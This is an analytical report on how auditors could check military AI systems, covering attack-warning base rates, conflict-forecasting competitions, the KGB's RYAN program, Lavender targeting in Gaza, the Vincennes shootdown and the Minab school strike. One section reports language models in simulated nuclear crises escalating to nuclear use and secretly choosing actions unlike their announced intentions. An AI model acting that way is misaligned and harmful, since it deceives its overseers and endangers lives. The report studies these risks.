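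These results depend heavily on the base rate, meaning how often attacks happen. In a severe crisis, perhaps one month in ten precedes an attack. With the same error rates, the system would then be right in about 84% of its alarms. An auditor who hears that a ministry's warnings are "84% reliable" should ask which base rate the ministry assumed. Nobody can look up the correct rate, because choosing it requires judging whether today's standoff resembles an ordinary month or a severe crisis.

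The minister's 90% is a very strong claim by this standard. To raise the probability of an attack from one in 1,000 to 90%, the evidence would have to be about 9,000 times as likely before an attack as in a quiet month. The alarm in the example is only 47.5 times as likely (95% divided by 2%).

### Three hundred attacks

If the ministry claims that its system misses fewer than 1% of attacks, an auditor would want to test it on real ones. The arithmetic is the same as for testing a weapon. To be 95% confident in the claim, the auditor would need to see the system catch all of about 300 attacks (by the statistical rule of three), or all but one of about 475.

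At one attack per 1,000 months, it would take 25,000 years for a single pair of rivals to produce 300 attacks. Combining many pairs helps, but not enough, because the Correlates of War project, a widely used academic dataset, lists only 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and most of them began before the first satellite. A test on 20 recent attacks would be more realistic, but even if the system caught all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%. Deeks and colleagues also found it unclear whether enough accurate historical data exist.

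Many months pass without an attack, so the auditor can measure false alarms fairly well. But the government's response to a warning can make even that measurement unreliable. If the government mobilises after a warning and no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the mobilisation may have deterred the enemy. If it strikes first, it may never learn whether an attack was coming.

Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, warn that realistic tests of a military AI system may be impossible until leaders have made their decisions and the consequences have followed. After a pre-emptive strike, even the consequences might not show whether the system's warning was right.

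A state can therefore set an acceptable rate of missed attacks, as Deeks and colleagues suggest, but it can't show that its model meets a strict limit. A law that required this proof before a model could be used would in practice ban the use of models to forecast surprise attacks.

### Target labels are easier to check

A targeting system may produce thousands of labels a month, so an auditor can estimate its error rate from a random sample without waiting for a war to begin or finding 300 disasters. If 40 of 400 sampled labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.03). Journalists have reported the same 10% rate for Israel's Lavender system.

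The calculation requires someone to establish what each building or person really was. Suppose that investigators confirm 40 errors in a sample of 400 cases but can't determine the truth in another 60. The error rate in the sample could then be anywhere from 10% to 25%, before allowing for chance. The unresolved cases may well include a larger share of errors than the rest, because a strike can destroy the evidence that the target was misidentified.

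The sample also has to come from all the labels, not only those that led to strikes or complaints. Even a perfect sample would not show how many real targets the system had missed, and the result might not hold in another city or after the enemy changed its habits. But these are ordinary inspection problems, and an auditor with time and access can reduce them.

### How well conflict forecasting does

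The best public evidence on forecasting war comes from competitions in which research teams submit predictions before anyone knows the outcome. VIEWS, an early-warning project led by researchers in Oslo and Uppsala, has run two. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that most models in the first competition did worse than a forecast of no change in the number of deaths. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss new conflicts in previously peaceful places. *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that a forecast combining the models was significantly better than the average individual one.

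For the second competition, 13 teams forecast monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 in armed conflicts involving at least one state. They had to give probabilities for different death tolls instead of a single number. The organisers also tested the methods on the years 2018 to 2023.

The main score measures how far a forecast was from what happened, so lower is better. For a forecast of a single number, it is the size of the error. This makes "always zero" hard to beat, even though it would miss every war. Suppose a district has no deaths in 99 months out of 100, and 101 deaths in the other month. Someone who always predicts zero scores 1.01 on average. Someone who knows the odds but not the month, and so always gives a 1% chance of 101 deaths, scores 1.00, which is only 1% better.

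Real data have the same problem. Of all monthly observations for whole countries, 87% contain no deaths. Hegre and colleagues give these average scores for three simple methods over 2018 to 2023:

| Simple method, for whole countries | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Always predict zero deaths | 56.84 |
| Repeat the last known month | 158.16 |
| Use the country's past 12 months as the range of likely outcomes | 49.36 |

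Repeating the last known month did badly mainly because its forecasts for 2023 extended the heavy fighting of October 2022 through the whole year. In February 2025, with the live test still running, PRIO reported that the 12-month method, which needs no machine learning, was ahead of every team's model, both for countries and for smaller areas.

The team that went on to rank first among the entries for smaller areas works at the German armed forces' university in Munich. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, divide Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each about 55 kilometres wide near the equator. The sources cited here do not show whether the Munich model also overtook the simple method by the end of the live test. It did beat the simple methods below on the earlier years:

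| Year | Munich model | Always zero | Past 12 months of the square and its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.147 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.250 |

In 2021 and 2022, the model's lead over the last method was less than half a percent. A few very large death tolls dominated the averages in those years, and none of the methods came close to predicting them. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that small gaps in the score can reflect sizable improvements, because more than 99% of the observations are zeros. Their simulations support this, and the model's lead is clearer when they count only countries and years with violence.

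That is a fair defence of the model, but it won't reassure a minister who needs to know about a large new war. The model is also better at predicting where people will die than when, and a 30-day warning is mostly about when. In one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model estimated the chance of violence at below 1% before a significant number of people died there. In other squares it estimated a higher risk because of nearby fighting, but no deaths followed.

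Other systems have similar limits. The World Resources Institute's *Conflict Forecast* (2024) predicts whether a place will see at least ten conflict deaths in the next 12 months, and warns users that half of its conflict predictions are false positives. The other half are correct, a far higher share than 4.5%, largely because conflicts of that size are much more common than surprise attacks by one state on another. According to *The geometry of conflict* (2026), models that follow how a conflict changes over time probably can't predict reliably 12 months ahead, and six months is the best compromise.

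PRIO has also publicised an AI system's forecast of where the most people would die in battle in 2026: Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked that February, is not among them. The list ranks places by expected deaths, not by the chance of a new war, so Iran's absence isn't a failed prediction, but the list doesn't answer the minister's question either.

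Intelligence agencies have secret data and might do better than any of these public models, but they have the same small number of past attacks to test against.

### The KGB's computer and the fear of a first strike

At least one government has used a computer to estimate how close it was to being attacked. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began running a program called RYAN in 1979 to warn of a surprise American nuclear strike. Most of the public detail comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, published it after a 12-year effort to get it declassified.

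Military and economic specialists designed RYAN themselves instead of training a program on past attacks, so it was not machine learning. It reportedly contained 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

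The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, which it fixed at 100. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and military chiefs were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, reportedly received results monthly.

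A large intelligence collection effort supported the RYAN program. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He hastily set up an institute to decide what they should look for and gave it until November, although its staff asked for more time. Some officers in the field thought the rush had produced "poorly conceived requirements". The KGB then told its stations abroad to report on NATO war plans, preparations to launch missiles and the political decisions that would lead to war. Czechoslovakia's intelligence service collected for RYAN under five headings, including civil defence.

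Officers with orders to find signs of an attack were likely to find some. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, the exercise used new release procedures, and participants several times referred to B-52 flights as nuclear "strikes". Both matched signs on an official Soviet list of preparations for an attack. The Americans also added to the alarm unintentionally through some of their double agents, who the FBI found had passed on material that could suggest that the United States was able and willing to strike first.

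An auditor who checked only RYAN's arithmetic might have found little wrong. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. American simulations suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. But the score measured strength, not American intentions. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, and that assumption mattered more than any of the model's 40,000 elements.

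It is unclear how much RYAN influenced the Politburo. The Board found no evidence that any military plan depended on RYAN, but suspected that a numerical model appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers. Historians still argue about how serious the war scare was, and a CIA review in 1984 played down the danger. The fact that no attack happened doesn't show whether the risk was 1% or 20%, because peace was the more likely outcome at either level.

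### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A government could now put a similar question to a language model. Nobody can test its answer on hundreds of real crises, but researchers can run simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

On each turn, both models first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the player affected knew that it was an accident. Each model took part 14 times, including both sides of one game against itself. The table gives the share of those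 appearances in which it reached each level:

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most peaceful action any of them took was to return to the starting position. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This should worry a government under a 30-day warning, because the warning is a deadline.

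The last column represents only three cases. In two of them, the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war, and in the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Claude appeared only 14 times, so its 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

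The models also played leaders, not advisers. A model that plays to win a game may behave differently when an official asks it for options, and the official can reject its advice. In a 2024 study that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, and found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

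Such games are useful to an auditor because they are easy to repeat. A defence ministry could give its own model the role of adviser and run the same crisis 500 times with a deadline and 500 times without. If the model recommended a strike in 5% of the first group and 1% of the second, the auditor would have found a weakness without needing evidence from a real war. The auditor could not tell from the games which recommendation was right, or whether a 90% risk estimate from the same model was accurate.

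### What an auditor can still examine

The auditor can start with the data. Conflict datasets rely heavily on news reports, and Mittermaier and colleagues point out that coverage depends on what editors find newsworthy and whether information can reach reporters. A district with few recorded events may be one that journalists could not enter. For secret intelligence, the auditor can ask, as the RYAN case suggests, what the collectors were ordered to look for and whether anyone also recorded signs that no attack was coming. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) calls for better access to data and code even for systems that have no military secrets to protect.

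An auditor can also inspect the assumptions behind an estimate if someone has written them down. The most important are the base rate, the definition of an attack, and the reason for treating each indicator as evidence of intent. The auditor can vary these, as with the base rate above, to see how much the estimate changes. RYAN's score of 45 would have crossed the danger line at 40 if it had fallen by 11%, so moderate errors in the weights could have turned a worrying result into an emergency. A ministry that reports "90%" should also have to report the range that other reasonable assumptions would give.

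The closest an auditor can come to testing the model against reality is to check its predictions of lesser events, such as border clashes, missile tests and mobilisations, which are common enough to count. According to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), 77 countries had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. A model is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. If it gives 200 separate events a 70% chance each, about 140 should happen, and chance alone would rarely take the total below 127 or above 153. If only 100 happened, the auditor would know that the model was overconfident.

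Such a test should use forecasts that the ministry logged before the events. A language model's training data may include accounts of past events, so a good score on old questions is weak evidence of forecasting skill. ForecastBench, a public test described by Epoch AI, avoids this problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet, some of them drawn from ACLED's conflict data. *FutureEval* (2026), from the forecasting-tournament company Metaculus, reports that professional human forecasters had beaten AI systems by a large margin in every live season up to that spring. It also reports that all outside claims that AI had matched them came from tests on questions whose answers already existed. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

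A model that is well calibrated on border clashes may not be well calibrated on surprise attacks, because a government that plans one tries to look normal. Payne's games contain a small-scale example. The models usually predicted their opponents well in games without a deadline, but Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's past restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. An auditor who checked only the ordinary turns would have rated those predictions too highly.

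The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed a way to use estimates that nobody can verify. In 1984 American agencies had stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and the Board thought the evidence did not justify such confidence. It wanted analysts to set out each main explanation of the evidence and give it two weights, one for how likely it was and one for how much wrongly rejecting it would harm the United States. For the minister, the explanations might be an exercise, an attempt at intimidation or a real attack.

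Using only those two weights would be dangerous in a decision about striking first, because wrongly dismissing a real attack would do so much harm that even a small chance of one could seem to justify force. The minister also needs to weigh the harm of striking when no attack was coming, as Deeks and colleagues recommend. During Able Archer, the American officers in charge saw signs that Soviet forces were going on alert and did nothing. The Board credited them with minimising the risk, but noted that they had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what those signs might mean.

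## Do the people who approve strikes catch the system's errors?

Each of the views above relies to some degree on a person who reads a system's output and can reject it. The US military, for example, says that humans make the final decisions in its war with Iran, in which a strike hit a school in Minab. The American officers in charge during Able Archer judged well on instinct, but no software was advising them. People who are advised by software may accept its advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject good advice in favour of their own worse judgement (algorithm aversion).

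### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned three identifying features, such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten test rounds. After they answered, a supposed teammate usually offered advice, and they could change their answer. The teammate was either a human analyst or an AI, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether its advice was right.

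People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they have learned. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

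Switching is correct when the advice is right, so the most knowledgeable people may have been either good at judging when to switch or just stubborn. Among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to switch, which supports the view that they used good judgment. But only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

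In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the same task that members of the public had done in a 2022 survey. They compared the cadets with 702 of the survey's respondents who were of similar age and education. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public.

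Training may explain the difference, since West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about making decisions under pressure. But the cadets took the survey three years later than the public, when more people had used AI, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets also got 77% of practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, although the original difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. An experiment to show that training causes the improvement would need to train a random half of a group and test everyone.

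Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make under-trust a much bigger problem than over-trust. That figure is probably misleading, so the experiment is much better evidence on over-trust than on under-trust. The paper counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and its totals seem to include every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524, and the paper reports 516). A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore apparently count as having rejected the advice.

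Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions called the adviser extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the public. The "tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others, so the cadets were responding to a label. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it would be one only if the description were true. An officer who relies on an inflated test certificate could make the same mistake with a real system.

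More accurate software can also make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Higher accuracy can still reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and its reviewers relax and catch only 20% of its errors instead of 70%, the share of all labels that are wrong and get past them falls from 3% to 1.6%. But the human check now contributes very little, and the reviewers may not notice if the system's accuracy drops in a new city.

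### Lavender in Gaza

No lives were at stake in these experiments, and participants had only ten aircraft to judge. The best-documented case of large-scale approval in a real war is Israel's use of Lavender, although the Israeli military disputes much of the account.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a score. Anyone who scored above a threshold was listed as a potential target. At its peak, the list contained about 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior members of Hamas.

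According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Officers could also accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

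The Israeli military (IDF) told The Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the IDF used no AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. The IDF (2024) adds in a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, that an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised officer must approve the finding, and a commander decides whether to strike. Under these rules, Lavender can never be the only basis for a target.

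Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald in December 2024, supports this reading. Its sources said that vetting took from three minutes to five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. They also said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, cut this to one when the war began, and sometimes attacked with none. Kahn and colleagues cite the investigation when they call the reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect". That conclusion is too strong, because one of the Post's sources said that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

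The IDF's denial that it predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Three people told the Post that Lavender scored individuals. +972 Magazine also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold.

If 10% of 37,000 labels were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who were not militants. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so this figure is not a death toll. Each wrong label would also have undermined the legal judgement that followed, in which an officer weighs civilian deaths against military advantage. An officer might accept 15 civilian deaths to kill a militant, but if the man is not a militant, killing him brings no military advantage to weigh against those deaths.

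The checks shrank because time was short. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war. Split evenly among them, approving all 37,000 names would have taken each soldier about 41 minutes at 20 seconds a name, but 617 hours at five hours a name, or more than seven weeks of 12-hour days.

### What was wrong with the sample check?

The army deserves some credit for checking at all, and its sample of several hundred names was large enough to give a fairly precise figure. But the check was not an independent audit, because the checkers belonged to the organisation that wanted the targets. It also had other flaws that a larger sample would not have fixed.

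The staff checked Lavender's results by asking whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which was the wrong test because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition of "operative", they would have marked a civil defence worker as a correct result.

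The checkers also needed information that did not contain Lavender's errors. One officer said that the most common mistake happened when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother. A checker who looked up the phone's owner in the records Lavender used would have confirmed the mistaken identification.

According to one officer, the army then lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short and attacked people with lower scores, for whom the 90% accuracy rate may not have held. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the original threshold covered 20,000 people, of whom 10% were wrongly included, and that a lower threshold added 17,000 more, of whom 30% were wrongly included. The list would then contain 7,100 errors, or 19%. Whatever the real figures were, the army would have needed to check a new sample each time it moved the threshold.

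After sampling Lavender's errors, the army made its worst mistake by removing most of the work that might have caught them. Checking that a target was male caught only the errors in which Lavender had picked a woman. Nobody seems to have measured how many wrong names remained after the human check, which an auditor would have wanted to know.

One officer who defended Lavender said he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He may have been right, but to know, the army would have had to measure its analysts' error rate too. In earlier wars it had put only senior commanders on its target lists, after a long investigation of each one, so the realistic alternative to Lavender, with its 10% error rate, was probably a much shorter list.

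Lavender's companion system, Gospel, suggests buildings and other physical targets. A former chief of staff said that analysts had once found about 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day. Senior commanders may have known even less than the people below them. One former senior military official told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. An internal audit had found that some software for processing Arabic made errors with key slang, but commanders could not account for those errors without knowing which findings depended on the software.

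Another program estimated how many people were in a building, partly by counting mobile phones nearby, and showed a green light if it put occupancy at 25% or less. A soldier who used it pointed out that children don't have phones and that batteries run out. The commander saw the light and would have learned about these gaps only by asking how the program worked.

### The crew of the *Vincennes*

Giving people more authority over the machine does not always prevent errors. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, even though the machine's data were correct.

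The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes between a ship detecting the airliner and hitting it. An operator on the ship picked up a military identification code and reported a possible F-14. The code may have come from another aircraft at the airfield, because the operator's device did not automatically track the airliner after takeoff. The ship's main combat system, Aegis, never recorded that code from the airliner.

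One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, and nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label. Shortly before the captain gave the order to fire, a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, but Aegis showed it climbing steadily, to about 13,000 feet. Three others supported the report of a descent, but the investigation could not establish whether each of them had read the altitude for themselves.

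Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that the captain had acted reasonably and that the altitude error was probably not decisive. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, and the aircraft was approaching without answering warnings. But the captain of the *Sides*, a nearby American frigate, judged the same aircraft no threat to his ship, partly because of its course and because he detected no fighter radar.

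Crowe's review contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who present the case as algorithm aversion and say the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, so people had to do that. The crew's error was more a misreading of good data than a rejection of good advice. The data were also hard to read, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and operators had to compare successive altitude figures in the middle of a battle.

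Crowe recommended showing this on the large screens. He also wanted a designated officer to confirm or correct important reports, such as a descent, as the captain approached the point of firing. That job is much narrower and more useful than "human oversight" because the officer has a single fact to check against the instruments, which takes a few seconds.

### Small groups deciding on war

A captain decides in minutes and largely alone, whereas a leader and a few advisers usually decide whether to go to war, with days or weeks to discuss it. The group often catches no more errors than one person would. The psychologist Irving Janis called the tendency of close-knit groups to value agreement over judgement *groupthink*. Members keep their doubts to themselves and take one another's silence for consent. In one of Janis's main examples, the Bay of Pigs, President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger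 opposed the landing in writing but said little in the decisive meetings, and he later regretted not saying more.

A risk score could make it easier or harder for advisers to challenge a strike. If the leader favours a strike and the model gives a 90% chance of attack, an adviser with doubts has to dispute the views of the leader and the other advisers, as well as a number that none of them can check. If the model gives 10%, the adviser can cite that number as evidence. The score may therefore help most when it contradicts the leader, but that is also when the leader has most reason to ignore it.

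Suppose that a 90% warning is badly flawed and that each of five advisers independently has a 30% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), but the chance that a majority notices is only 16%. A group that goes with the majority will therefore usually miss the flaw, even though at least one adviser has probably seen it. Letting any single adviser demand an answer before the decision would make the group much more likely to catch the flaw. It would also cause some needless delays, so it suits a government with 30 days' warning better than someone with as little time as the captain of the *Vincennes* had.

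Someone who notices a problem may be unable to reach the people who make the decision. Two former Israeli commanders told the Post that the focus on technology had eroded a "culture of warning" in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, where junior analysts could once brief top commanders directly. Before 7 October, an analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Other failures contributed to the surprise, and the two former commanders were critics of the unit's leadership. People missed the threat partly because they had come to expect the technology to find it, whereas Lavender's errors were in the system's own output. The aircraft experiments could not test such errors of omission.

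The usual remedy is structured dissent, which means giving someone the job of disagreeing. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked his brother Robert and his aide Theodore Sorensen to challenge every proposal, and he stayed away from some meetings so that others would speak freely. The crisis ended well, but a single success is little evidence that structured dissent works. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, and it still had one when Hamas took Israel by surprise in October 2023.

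Experiments are not very encouraging either. Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne (2022) found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, whether or not the group had a leader, and that diverse groups did no better. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people produced more original ideas when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced a devil's advocate. The "challenge function" that Yee-Kuang Heng proposes would therefore probably work better if its analysts actually doubted the estimate and could delay a decision until someone answered them.

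### Which checks have evidence behind them?

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice is one of the best-supported ways to reduce over-reliance on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists it among the methods that have done so in experiments. An analyst would look at the satellite image, write down what the building appears to be, and only then see the system's label. But everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and the public still followed wrong advice 18% of the time. The method is also slow, so an army that wants 100 targets a day may use it only for strikes near homes or schools.

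Explanations have a more mixed record. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. Explanations should therefore help with target labels, which an analyst can often check within seconds against a dated satellite image. But checking a forecast of war is almost as hard as making one. Deeks and colleagues want leaders to see satellite images and signs of stockpiling alongside the risk estimate, but this evidence may make an estimate of 90% more persuasive without making it easier to check.

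The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a call to a superior, the software's designers have made approval more likely. An army could easily fix this by requiring the same short written reason for both.

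Training reviewers is promising but unproven, and its effects may fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. Military reviewers might come to rely on the system more or less over time, so an army would have to test them again after months of routine use.

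None of this evidence supports relying on a brief approval by someone without independent information to catch errors. Such a reviewer can confirm that the paperwork is in order and can be held responsible afterwards, but has almost no way to find an error.

An army can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of fake weapons into their X-ray displays. An auditor could add 50 targets known to be wrong to a normal week's list, then remove any that the analysts approved before the list reached a pilot. If the analysts rejected 40 of the 50, they would be catching about 80% of such errors. At that rate, if a system with a 10% error rate produced a list of 37,000 names, about 740 of the 3,700 wrong names would get past the analysts. If the analysts rejected only two of the 50, they would be catching about 4% of such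 errors, too few for their review to be a meaningful check.

A defence ministry could run the same test on warnings of war, though less often and only in exercises. It could give its staff a forecast of a 90% chance of war, based partly on a year-old report of troop movements, and see whether anyone objects before the forecast reaches the minister.

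## The Minab school strike and the inquiry into it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. According to press accounts of an unpublished Pentagon review, the military's records of the site were about ten years out of date, the Maven software recommended it as a target, and commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence. The strike has become the main example in arguments about AI and targeting, although the public knows little about what the software contributed.

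### The strike and the number of dead

Saturday is a working day in Iran, so the children were at school when attacks elsewhere in the country began. At about 11 a.m. the school decided to close, and staff began phoning parents. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, worked with Sky News to reconstruct the strikes that followed. The first missiles reached the area at about 11:22. Nine strikes landed within a minute and a half. The school was the fourth building they hit, and many parents were still on their way there.

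Weapons experts identified a missile in video from the scene as a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in this war. President Trump at first blamed Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Cooper heads Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs the war. On 24 June Trump was still saying "I don't think it was us", according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

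News reports often call it a girls' school, but it also taught boys, on a separate floor. Counts of the dead differ, as Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), a United Nations transcript and later news reports show:

| Who gave the count | When (2026) | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, quoted by Amnesty International | 3 March | 150 | 120 |
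| Iranian authorities, quoted by Amnesty International | March | 168 | 119 in published photographs |
| UN special rapporteur on education, in the United Nations transcript | March | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Minab's prosecutor, quoted by Shalev | April | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian officials, quoted by Stewart and Ali | July | More than 175 | Not given separately |
| UN fact-finding mission, quoted by Shalev | September | 157 | 123 |

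The first row is the sum of the agency's own categories. The agency announced "at least 110" dead children, but its figures of 66 boys and 54 girls total 120.

The prosecutor's and the mission's figures are probably the most reliable, because identifying the bodies took months. In July, officials said DNA tests had matched newly found remains to 32 pupils. Searchers found no trace of three others, which may explain why the mission counted three more children than the prosecutor, though not why the totals differ by only one. CNN's *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) also gives the figure of 156. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026) gives a higher figure of at least 178, which includes people killed in another American strike, on a sports centre in Lamerd.

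### How the school became a target

The school building had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, in which a wall between the school and the compound first appeared between 2013 and 2016. A football pitch was visible from above by 2017, and the school's walls had been painted pink and blue by 2018. The school also had a website.

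According to Middle East Eye, The New York Times found that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The technology news outlet The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes flaws in the DIA's target database and a delayed move to its replacement. An analyst had left a note that the site was a school, but the people preparing the targets missed it.

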